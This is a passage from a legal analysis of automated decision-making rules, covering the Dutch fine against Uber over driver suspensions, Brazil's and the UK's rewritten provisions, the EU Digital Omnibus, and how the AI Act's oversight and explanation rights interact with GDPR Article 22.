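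Under Article 83 of the GDPR, turnover sets the maximum fine for a company as large as Uber. Within that limit, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what damage they suffered, and whether the company had broken the rules before. The fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The number of drivers affected is therefore relevant to the amount, although it does not determine whether Uber broke the law.

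The argument for basing fines on turnover is that the same fine burdens a small company more than a large one. Foodinho's second fine, €5 million, was serious for a firm of its size, but Uber takes in that much in about an hour. If fines depended only on harm, a very large company could treat them as a minor cost of doing business, especially since authorities detect only some breaches.

Worldwide turnover has little to do with what happened to these drivers, because it includes Uber's food deliveries and its rides on other continents. The AP also used the turnover of 2025, at least two years after the violations it described. If Uber's turnover had been half as large in 2022, the same 1.85% would have produced about €412 million. The other €412 million would reflect only the company's growth while the case was pending, not any further harm to the drivers. However, using the turnover from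 the time of the breach would reward a growing company for dragging out an investigation.

The fine almost certainly exceeds the income that drivers lost. Suppose an average suspension cost a driver €300. Uber would have had to suspend drivers 2.75 million times to cause €825 million in losses, or about 23 times for each of the 120,000 drivers. It probably exceeds the cost of compliance by even more. If Uber had suspended 20,000 drivers a year and an employee had spent 15 minutes on each case at €50 an hour, the reviews would have cost €250,000 a year. (The larger cost to Uber might have been the fraud that continued while cases waited for review.)

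These figures are invented, but they suggest that the AP needs more than the drivers' losses and Uber's savings to justify the amount. It can cite the effect on each driver, who could lose a livelihood without warning, the length of the breach, and Uber's earlier fines. These are good reasons for a large fine, but whether they justify 46% of the maximum depends heavily on how many drivers the software blocked and for how long. The AP would have a stronger case if it published those numbers. PPC Land notes that the AP also has not said how much of the fine is for the automated decisions and how much is for the lack of information.

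### The appeal and the planned claim

Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision. Uber is also contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million, so none of the three penalties from the French complaint is final.

Large fines often change on appeal. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far. This figure is a poor guide to Uber's chances because it combines annulled fines with those still awaiting a ruling. The court could also agree with the AP on the law but reduce the amount. For example, if it decided that the short fraud suspensions had no significant effect, the findings on low ratings could stand, but the full €825 million would be hard to defend.

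The drivers receive nothing from the fine. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, founder of PersonalData.IO, told Reuters in August that the association was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. Drivers Representation & Advocacy (DRA), a British group founded by Yaseen Aslam, is working with PersonalData.IO and the French organisation Force Ouvrière INV on a collective claim for UK drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber’s €825m ‘robo-firing’ fine signals next gig economy battle, DRA warns* reports that the claim would cover algorithmic management, access to data and Uber's approach to pay. In August DRA was still inviting drivers to register their interest and had not filed anything.

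This is separate from the collective action over pay and ride allocation that Stichting WIE International has already brought in Amsterdam. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports that the Amsterdam claim also challenges the use of drivers' data to develop AI systems. Some drivers could have an interest in both cases, since a driver may lose income both from a suspension and from the way Uber calculates pay.

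The AP's findings would help drivers who claim compensation for suspensions, but each would still have to show that the breach caused her a loss. The amount is fairly easy to estimate from her earnings in the preceding weeks. A driver who usually made €120 a day after costs and could not work for four days lost about €480, less anything she earned on another app in that time. Uber would probably argue that an employee would have suspended her anyway. That may be true if she did cheat passengers, but the defence is weak if Uber reinstated her after a few days, because its own later review suggests that a person looking at the file at the start might have left her account open.

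### Recruitment in 2027

According to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, the European Data Protection Board has chosen automated decision-making in hiring, including AI tools, for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. National authorities will examine how employers who use candidate screening tools respect the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and whether applicants can access information about them.

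Authorities join such an action voluntarily. Depending on national procedure, they may gather facts, open new investigations or follow up on existing ones. They often work from a common questionnaire or audit guide, but the European Data Protection Board had not issued one for recruitment by early December 2026. According to its announcement of the 2026 action, *Coordinated Enforcement Framework*, the Board combines and analyses the national results so that authorities can follow up on particular problems nationally or across Europe.

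Recruitment will be harder to assess than Uber's suspensions, because an employer can usually point to a recruiter who made the final choice. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, the software ranks them, and the recruiter reads the top 40 applications carefully before inviting six people to interview. She has exercised real judgement about those 40, but the other 360 lost their chance because of their rank, even though the software never formally rejected anyone. Privacy Track describes the same problem with tools that hide low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view. An authority would need to ask how many applications nobody opened, as well as how often recruiters overrule the software, since a recruiter cannot overrule the ranking of people she never sees.

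## Legislators who rewrote the rule: Brazil, the United Kingdom and the EU

Since 2018, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the European Commission have all tried to change the legislation that courts and regulators have to apply. Brazil still gives people a right to have automated decisions reviewed, but no longer guarantees that a person will review them. The UK kept human review but removed most of its ban on automated decisions. The Commission proposed widening the exception to the EU's ban that companies use most, but EU governments removed that change from their draft within months.

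### Brazil deletes four words

As first enacted in August 2018, Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect their interests, including decisions that define their personal, professional, consumer or credit profile. The article has never banned automated decisions. Its threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because the decision need not have legal or similarly significant effects. Because the article mentions credit profiles by name, a Brazilian borrower can argue much more easily than OQ could that she can challenge the score itself.

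Brazil's guarantee of review by a natural person lasted just over four months. In December 2018, before Article 20 had taken effect, President Michel Temer removed the guarantee by provisional measure, a decree that applies at once but lapses unless Congress turns it into an ordinary law. Congress did so in 2019 but restored human review in a separate paragraph, which left the details to the data protection authority. The authority was to take account of a company's nature and size or the volume of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro signed the law that July but vetoed the paragraph, and Congress did not override the veto.

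Bolsonaro explained the veto by telling Congress that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. He also thought it would disrupt credit risk analysis and reduce the supply of consumer loans. The vetoed paragraph already dealt with the first concern by allowing lighter rules for small companies. The effect on lending depends on how many people request a review. If a lender rejects 10,000 applications a month, 5% of those applicants request a review, and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 125 hours, less than one full-time employee works in a month.

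In an article on Article 20, Silva and Silva point out that the law no longer specifies whether a person or the system itself carries out the review, and that this creates legal uncertainty. Read literally, the law allows a bank to respond to a complaint about its software by having the same software repeat the assessment.

Even that can help some people. If the woman whom Beispielbank refused proves that the unpaid phone bill was her former flatmate's, the bank can delete it, run the model again and approve the loan without anyone exercising judgement. But if she writes that her parents will guarantee the loan, running the model again will produce the same refusal, because it has no input for a guarantor.

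Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law entitles people to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, subject to trade secrets. If a company withholds the information on that ground, the data protection authority may audit its system for discrimination. The CJEU was stricter in the Dun & Bradstreet case, requiring companies to give the disputed information to an authority or court.

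### A driver before the Superior Court of Justice

On 18 June 2024 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court on questions of federal statute, ruled in the case of a ride-hailing driver whose account the platform had deactivated for allegedly breaking its rules (REsp 2.135.783). The Third Panel, with Justice Nancy Andrighi as rapporteur, treated the information behind the deactivation as the driver's personal data, so the LGPD applied. A platform therefore has to tell a driver why it has suspended him and, if he asks, review the decision and let him defend himself.

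The driver nevertheless lost. The court accepted that a platform may suspend someone immediately and hear his defence afterwards if the alleged conduct is serious enough. The platform may then remove him if it considers his explanation and still finds that he broke the rules.

The Dutch data protection authority said when it fined Uber that a person should review such a case before the driver loses access, not afterwards as in the Brazilian ruling. Blocking the driver first is easier to defend when a passenger reports an assault than when software detects a string of odd detours, because waiting a day after an assault report could put somebody in danger. A driver with low ratings should also do better under the Brazilian ruling than one accused of a crime, since poor ratings hardly call for an immediate block.

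Review in Brazil thus requires reasons, a chance to reply and some consideration of the reply. In 2019 this last requirement would have restored much of the human review that the veto removed, because only a person could read a driver's account of a disputed trip and respond sensibly. Language models can now do this too. A platform might therefore comply with the ruling without employing human reviewers, and the current text of Article 20 would not clearly prevent it.

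Lower courts have demanded little proof of how platforms conduct these reviews. In one later case, judges sided with a platform because it had notified the driver, let him use its internal review procedure and confirmed its decision after reassessing the case. In another, an appeal court reversed a judgment in a driver's favour. It accepted the platform's own system screens as evidence of how he had used the app, and noted that the platform had warned him about his cancellation rate and reviewed the deactivation. Brazilian judges have less reason than the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had in Uber's case to ask what employees contributed to each decision, because Brazilian law no longer requires employees to contribute anything.

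### The United Kingdom drops most of the ban

When the UK left the EU, it kept the GDPR as domestic law, known as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. According to *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, the government thought the old rules were too complex and wanted to remove obstacles to innovation and efficiency while keeping safeguards against unfairness.

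Article 22A defines a decision as "solely" automated if people had "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Many European cases had depended on the meaning of "solely". The definition puts the main idea of the 2018 guidelines into the statute, so the rule still applies if a clerk just stamps every refusal. But the Act doesn't define "meaningful", and it names only one factor that anyone applying the test must consider. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, quotes this factor as "the extent to which the decision is reached" by profiling.

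That factor resembles the SCHUFA test, but the Act uses it for a different purpose. The CJEU's test for whether the *agency* had made a decision was whether a lender draws strongly on the score. In the UK, strong reliance on a score is evidence that the *lender's* clerk was not meaningfully involved. A bank that computes its own scores, and whose clerks nearly always follow them, would have trouble under Article 22A, whereas the SCHUFA ruling left such a bank's position unclear. But profiling is only one factor, and a British court could still find that a clerk who spent half an hour on a file was meaningfully involved even if she agreed with the score. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after Brexit, but they may take it into account.

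Under the old article, a controller needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to make a decision without meaningful human involvement. It can now generally rely on any lawful ground for processing data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides safeguards. The Act excludes one ground, a new list of "recognised" interests such as preventing crime. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a change from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

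The safeguards in Article 22C require the controller to inform people about the decisions it has taken about them, let them make representations, provide human intervention and let them contest the outcome. The old Article 22(3) included all of these except the duty to inform, which was in the general articles on transparency. This is an improvement for people who would otherwise not know that software had turned them down.

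Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in written evidence to Parliament that, except where sensitive data are at stake, the bill would abolish the right not to have computers make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement. It also thought the government was missing a chance to make the safeguards clearer. Under the Act, everyone may still ask for human intervention, but a ban also protects people who never ask. The Dutch authority's research suggests that many people do not know they can ask.

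### Where the British ban survives

Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions based wholly or partly on sensitive data. Such a decision may be fully automated in only two situations. In the first, the person has given explicit consent to the processing of all the personal data behind the decision. In the second, the decision is necessary for a contract or has a basis in law, and the processing also serves a substantial public interest.

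Biometric data that a company uses to identify someone are sensitive too. Article 22B therefore applies if a platform's facial recognition wrongly fails to match a driver to her account and software then blocks her, whereas if software blocks a driver for low ratings, the platform only has to provide the safeguards. The same distinction would apply to an employment service. The Austrian jobseeker score used health data, so a British copy would fall under the stricter rule if advisers had no meaningful role, but a version without health data would not.

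The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox points out. If software deactivated a driver in January, the driver can therefore argue that the platform had no exception under the old article, but a driver deactivated in March can make that argument only if the decision used sensitive data. The change may matter less to drivers if a company in the EU controls their data, as in the Amsterdam cases, because they can still rely on the EU's version of the GDPR.

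Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations specifying when there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement and which kinds of decision count as similarly significant. The minister could settle in one document questions that took the Dutch courts two years, such as whether allocating rides affects drivers significantly. Regulations could tighten the rule by providing that review without access to the underlying data is never meaningful, or loosen it by providing that a brief look at the screen always is. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, another law firm's analysis, advises companies to watch for such regulations and keep records of their review procedures.

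Until a minister acts, the main guidance comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. It published a draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, nearly eight weeks after the new rules took effect. The law firm Stevens & Bolton attributes the guidance to both the Act and the rapid spread of AI-driven systems. Like the EU guidelines of 2018, the guidance does not bind judges.

### "Necessary", even if a person could decide

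In the EU, the Commission tried to change Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a bill of 19 November 2025 that would amend several data and cybersecurity laws. Its formal title is *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Commission put its changes to the AI Act in a separate omnibus. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, sets the old and new wording side by side.

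In the Commission's version, a decision with legal or similarly significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" it meets one of the conditions. The Commission also adds to the contract condition that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by software alone.

EDRi (2026) objected in a position paper that the first change turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Read literally, the two mean nearly the same thing, because "only where" still forbids every automated decision that meets none of the conditions. The CJEU had already held that Article 22 was a ban, so the new sentence could even be read as a tidier statement of existing law. But EU judges usually read exceptions to a ban narrowly, and they might read conditions attached to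 a permission more generously. The new sentence also no longer mentions the person's right.

The second change would have had a much larger effect. In the Universal Versand case, the Austrian Oberster Gerichtshof asked whether the decision has to be necessary for the contract or whether automating it does. Under the Commission's wording, the decision has to be necessary. A bank cannot grant a loan without deciding whether to lend, so hardly any lending decision would fail this test, and the bank would never have to explain why a clerk could not have made the decision. A shop that automatically rejected job applicants because of their purchases might still fail, because an employer does not need shopping data to conclude an employment contract.

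The Commission's approach is defensible, because a company with enough staff could take almost any decision by hand. If that possibility were enough to defeat the exception, no company could ever use it, and the legislators presumably meant it to apply to something. Business groups also supported the clarification, saying that Article 22 should not reach too far. But the Austrian judges had suggested a test that would keep the exception usable, namely whether people could do the work with reasonable effort. The Commission's text would have ruled out that test, under which Uber could match thousands of drivers and passengers by software, but a mail-order company would still have to explain why nobody could look at its refusals.

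### One loan and one account under the new texts

The table compares the position of a woman when a bank's software refuses her a loan with that of a driver when a platform's software closes their account.

| Text | Refused borrower | Deactivated driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil since 2019 | Can demand a review, but the bank may leave it to software | Can demand reasons and a review, sometimes only after the suspension |
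| UK since February 2026 | The bank needs no exception but has to inform her and provide a person if she asks | The same, with a stricter rule if the software used facial recognition |
| The Commission's proposal of 2025 | The bank need not show that a clerk could not have decided, but she can still ask for a person | The platform could more easily call automation necessary, and could refuse some requests for data |

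A borrower who can already have a person reconsider her case would notice little difference if the UK rules or the Commission's proposal replaced the current GDPR. Companies that have no exception now stand to gain most. The Austrian credit agency KSV1870, for example, had no contract with the consumer it scored. In the UK, such an agency no longer needs a contract, a law or consent unless it uses sensitive data. It is unclear whether the Commission's proposal would have helped KSV1870, because the text still refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which the Austrian authority had read to mean the agency itself.

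The proposal's effect on drivers would have depended largely on what it means to *perform* a contract. Calculating the pay for a ride is part of performing it, so the proposal would have strengthened Uber's position against drivers who, like those in the Dutch collective action, want to stop automated pay. Closing an account, however, ends the contract. A platform would probably argue that it must remove fraudsters to run the service for everyone else, but removing a driver is hard to describe as performing the contract with that driver.

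Another part of the omnibus could have hurt drivers more than the new Article 22. It would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses her rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". The controller would need only reasonable grounds to believe that the request was excessive. The British drivers in the Amsterdam cases wanted their data as evidence in an employment dispute. Uber failed to convince the court that their requests were an abuse, but it would have had a much better argument under the Commission's text. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Muna Turki used the Uber drivers as her example when she reported on the study for netzpolitik.org in November 2026.

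### The Council takes the change out

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, responded on 10 February 2026 with the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026). They wanted the text to keep the in-principle prohibition that the CJEU had recognised, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Their tone was milder than that of EDRi, which opposed reopening Article 22 at all. In the EDPB's press release, *Digital Omnibus*, they asked legislators to clarify the changes to make them "meaningful and legally sound".

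Cuatrecasas reports that the authorities supported a clearer definition of abusive access requests, but did not want it to depend on whether the person had a purpose other than data protection, since the GDPR also protects other fundamental rights. Such a test would have covered the drivers, who wanted to enforce their rights as workers.

Only ten days after the opinion, the Council of the EU, in which the member states negotiate, circulated its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) to delegations. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the text appeared to drop both the narrower definition of personal data and the changes to the structure of Article 22. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi welcomed this as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics and the authorities. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), however,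 complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplifying the GDPR and that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although the German objections it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, sets standards for pseudonymisation and makes it easier to use personal data for training AI. Her account mentions no change to Article 22, which fits EDRi's reading of the earlier draft.

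Parliament has been slower. Its industry and civil liberties committees, which share responsibility for the bill (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*), published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions that the civil liberties side had proposed earlier that month. The draft is only a starting point for negotiation, and noyb's *Ranking* grades members on more than 1,000 amendments they tabled concerning the GDPR and the rules on electronic privacy.

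Rudl reported in October that Parliament expected to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two institutions and the Commission could start negotiating a final text. That date now looks optimistic, because on 7 December 2026 Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus* reported that the talks in Parliament had stopped over divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Nordic business organisations used the pause to press for seven amendments of their own.

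Article 22 therefore still has its 2016 wording, and the CJEU may rule on what "necessary" means before Parliament has a position. If the court in Universal Versand holds that only the decision has to be necessary, companies will get most of what the Commission offered them without any change in the law. If it holds that the automation itself must be necessary, banks and platforms will have a strong reason to ask legislators to restore the deleted words.

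## The EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive: familiar words in new laws

By the time EU legislators were arguing about rewriting Article 22, two newer laws had already borrowed from it. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for organisations that develop or use AI systems. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, protects people who work through platforms such as Uber and Glovo. Both cover software that influences decisions about people. Their main rights do not require a decision to be based "solely" on automated processing, a requirement that caused many earlier claims to fail.

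| Subject | GDPR | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the software | The decision rests "solely" on automated processing | The decision is "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system | The software takes or supports the decision |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | The same, if the person also considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | Significant, with pay, assignments and accounts as examples |
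| Explanation | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements | An explanation of the decision, with written reasons in serious cases |
| Human role | Intervention on request | People who can oversee and override the system | A person must decide to suspend or close an account, and must review decisions on request |

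The AI Act works largely like product-safety law. Most duties fall on the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the "deployer", which uses it. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, allocating tasks according to workers' behaviour, and deciding on promotion or dismissal. Market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. For a bank, that authority is normally the financial supervisor, not the data protection authority that would handle a complaint under Article 22 of the GDPR.

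The AI Act does not replace Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "omnibus" that amended the Act in July 2026, confirms that the Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two narrow provisions. A credit agency that meets every requirement for high-risk systems could therefore still need an exception to Article 22's ban, as KSV1870 did when it scored the energy customer.

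A company can also fall under Article 22 without using an AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that many automated decision-making systems are outside the Act, because an AI system must infer from its input how to generate its output. If Beispielbank's staff chose the weights in its credit formula by hand, the bank could argue that the formula does not infer how to generate its output. That argument is weaker if the bank estimated the weights from past loans. Article 22 would cover the bank's automatic refusals in both cases.

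### When a system "materially influences" a decision

Under Article 6(3), a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do at least one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, look for patterns or deviations in earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. The law firm ADVANT Nctm reports that the Commission's examples include classifying documents and finding relevant regulations. The provider must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The omnibus kept both duties but shortened the registration form.

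"Materially influencing" is a lower bar than the SCHUFA test, which requires a lender to draw strongly on the score. Under Recital 53 of the AI Act, a system is exempt only if it has no impact on the substance of the decision. A score that is one of four serious considerations would not be exempt, even though the applicant probably could not use Article 22 against the agency. If a provider argued that a person makes the final decision, a regulator could cite Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which held that a score can be decisive even if an adviser has the power to overrule it. The provider might cite the Nuremberg court, which required proof that the score had decided the claimant's own case.

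Neither ruling fits Article 6(3) exactly, because both courts considered how people would use a score, whereas the article depends on what the provider intends the system to do. The provider has to classify its system before selling it, when there are no refusals to examine. It therefore avoids the uncertainty that Hoffmann criticised in the SCHUFA ruling, under which an agency's duties depend on what its customers' staff do later.

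It also gives providers a reason to understate what their products do. A company could sell software that ranks job applicants and describe the ranking as only preparation for a recruiter. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing promotes them. The guidelines are not binding, but market surveillance authorities will probably start from them. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reported that the consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

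For most of the systems in the earlier cases, how much the system influences the decision would not matter, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. SCHUFA's scores and Foodinho's excellence score are both profiling, so a provider of similar software could not avoid the high-risk classification by showing that clerks or managers often disregard the result.

Companies therefore have more reason to dispute whether their software profiles anyone. The AI Act adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, so earlier decisions on that definition are directly useful. Software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance evaluates them, while software that files their applications by vacancy does not. Allocating deliveries is harder to classify. A regulator could cite the Italian authority's finding that Deliveroo's order algorithm profiled riders, partly because it used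 their location. But Annex III covers task allocation only if it is based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Software that only picks the nearest rider may fall outside Annex III, in which case whether it profiles the rider makes no difference under Article 6.

The list's exception for detecting financial fraud applies only to the entry on credit scoring. The entry on work has no equivalent, so software that monitors Uber drivers for suspicious trips and leads to their removal would still be high-risk.

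### Human oversight as a duty

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay alert to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

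The wording resembles the 2018 guidelines on Article 22, in which a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, but the legal consequence is different. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. It does not in itself prevent high-risk status under the AI Act, as the law firm Freshfields explains in its analysis of the draft guidelines, although it may support a claim that the software does only limited or preparatory work. A bank whose clerks carefully reconsider every low score can therefore avoid Article 22 but still has to comply with the AI Act.

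In a dispute over whether oversight is adequate, a deployer could cite the second Austrian judgment on the jobseeker score, which relied on the advisers' training and the planned controls. A challenger could cite the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which wanted evidence of what Uber's employees had contributed to individual cases.

The Austrian judgment is the closer analogy for Article 14, which is mainly about design. The Amsterdam ruling is more relevant to whether the deployer's staff do their job, though it fits imperfectly because the Act does not generally require a person to check each decision. Suppose software refuses 300 loans a day while one employee watches the overall refusal rate and can switch the software off. The employee might notice that refusals have doubled since an update, but would not notice that the unpaid phone bill counted against one applicant was a flatmate's. This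 may count as oversight under Article 14, but it is not meaningful human involvement in that applicant's refusal. A bank should therefore not expect a certificate of compliance with the AI Act to settle an argument about Article 22.

The new duties should still produce evidence for such arguments. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, if the logs are under their control. The logs may show when the software flagged someone and when an employee opened the file. They cannot show what the employee was thinking, but a claim of careful review would be hard to believe if only three seconds had passed. A data protection authority can also obtain documents on the system through the market surveillance authority, under a provision that the omnibus clarified. It keeps its own power to demand information directly.

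Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Because this duty covers systems that only assist, it still applies when a clerk approves the result. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. A notice need not explain any particular decision, but people who receive one at least know to ask about the system.

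### An explanation even when a person decided

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to have certain AI-based decisions explained. The right applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as electricity or water supplies, are exempt.

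Article 86 of the AI Act would have helped the fourth Uber driver in the Amsterdam appeal, who lost his claim to an explanation because an employee had interviewed him. It would be enough that Uber based its decision on the software's output. A company that insists a person took part in a decision weakens the case for an explanation under the GDPR but strengthens the case for one under the AI Act.

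The person could cite the Dun & Bradstreet ruling to argue that a "clear and meaningful" explanation must be intelligible and describe what actually happened, so a formula alone is not enough. The deployer could answer that the CJEU was interpreting a right to information about the logic of an automated decision, whereas Article 86 covers only the system's role and the decision's main elements. The deployer might then disclose that a score counted heavily against an applicant without explaining how the score was produced.

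That answer is too convenient, because an applicant who learns only that her score was low does not know much about the main elements of a refusal if the score was the main reason for it. Article 86 may also go further than the GDPR in one respect. A clerk may reject an applicant partly because of her score and partly because he doubts her employment contract will last. His doubt is a main element of the decision, even though it is not part of the software's logic. Requiring the bank to mention it comes closer to the justification that Górski thought people should receive.

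Article 86 works less well when one company calculates a score and another uses it. Only the deployer must give an explanation, and only for its own decisions. SCHUFA runs its own scoring software, so it is the obvious deployer, but the bank refuses the loan. SCHUFA could argue that it took no decision, and the bank could argue that it only bought a score and never used an AI system. The CJEU closed the same gap under the GDPR in 2023.

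The applicant could cite the SCHUFA ruling and argue that producing a decisive score is itself a decision here too. But Article 86 distinguishes between a system's "output" and the decision based on it, so a court would have to treat the score as both. She may have a better argument against the bank, which builds the score into its own procedure and so arguably uses the system, even if the software runs on someone else's computers. The purpose of Article 86 supports that reading, because otherwise two companies could again defeat the right by dividing the work.

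Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right (Article 86(3)). An applicant refused by a fully automated decision should therefore rely on Article 15 of the GDPR. Consumers seeking credit can also rely on Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive, and platform workers have the Platform Work Directive. Article 86 is most useful to people with none of these protections, such as a job applicant rejected by a recruiter who looked at a software ranking. EU law, or national law that complies with it, may also restrict the Article 86 right.

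How much Article 86 adds to the GDPR depends partly on the disputed scope of the GDPR's Article 15. If the CJEU adopted Metikoš's reading of Article 15, the right to information would extend to partly automated decisions and cover some of the cases that now appear to fall only under Article 86.

Enforcement is another weakness. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, normally whichever is higher. On Uber's 2025 turnover, the limit would be roughly €1.34 billion, three quarters of the GDPR maximum. The list of provisions covered by that limit omits Article 86, so the penalty for refusing an explanation depends largely on national law. People may complain to a market surveillance authority, but these authorities developed to check products and have less of a background in helping individuals find out why they lost a job.

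### The omnibus moves the start date

The AI Act's rules for the systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers Articles 6, 14 and 26.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. A refused borrower could argue that Annex III already lists credit scoring and that this is enough for Article 86 to apply. The bank has the stronger argument, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which gives listed systems that status, does not apply to them until December 2027.

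Even then, the Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market by that date only if its design later changes significantly. According to the omnibus's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on sale. If a software company first sells a credit model in November 2027 and Beispielbank buys a copy with the same design in 2029, the bank may use it without the high-risk duties, and an applicant whom it refuses in 2030 may have no claim under Article 86. Lawyers will argue about whether retraining the model on new loans changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a new jobseeker score could not stay outside the rules indefinitely.

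The GDPR has no comparable exemption for old software, and during the transition Article 22 remains the main protection against automated decisions for most borrowers and job applicants. In 2025, the Commission and the European Data Protection Board began work on joint guidelines about how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. The high-risk guidelines deal only with classification, and note that a system on the list may still be unlawful under other rules.

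### Questions from Sofia

The district court in Sofia sent the CJEU 17 questions about a telephone bill on 25 November 2024, before any of these dates. *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, sets out the questions. The telecoms company Yettel had sued a customer who did not pay. According to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, the customer regards the automatic calculation of the fees as a decision covered by Article 86.

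The Sofia court asked whether the customer may learn which algorithm and parameters produced the invoices, whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether a judge can provide the human review. Many of the other questions concern ordinary consumer law, such as whether Yettel may base compensation for early termination on its standard price when the customer had agreed to a lower one.

Article 86 is a poor basis for this claim. Billing software that multiplies minutes by a tariff probably infers nothing, so it is probably not an AI system, and Annex III does not mention phone bills. Article 86 also does not provide a right to human review. Parsa, a lawyer and academic in Brussels who wrote about the case, argues that automating contractual decisions cannot justify weakening fundamental rights. That concern is fair, but the customer can raise it in other ways.

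The GDPR would be one of them, although none of the 17 questions cites it. The customer could compare his bill to Ola's automatic deductions, which the Amsterdam district court found significant because they affected the drivers' contractual rights. The comparison is imperfect because Ola had already taken the money, while Yettel still has to persuade a judge that the customer owes it. If the GDPR did apply, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling on trade secrets would answer much of the question about source code.

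The same court made another reference in July 2025, in a case between parties with the same names. The CJEU declared it manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because the request lacked sufficient information, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). A national court has to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to the national law in the case. The order therefore does not interpret Article 86.

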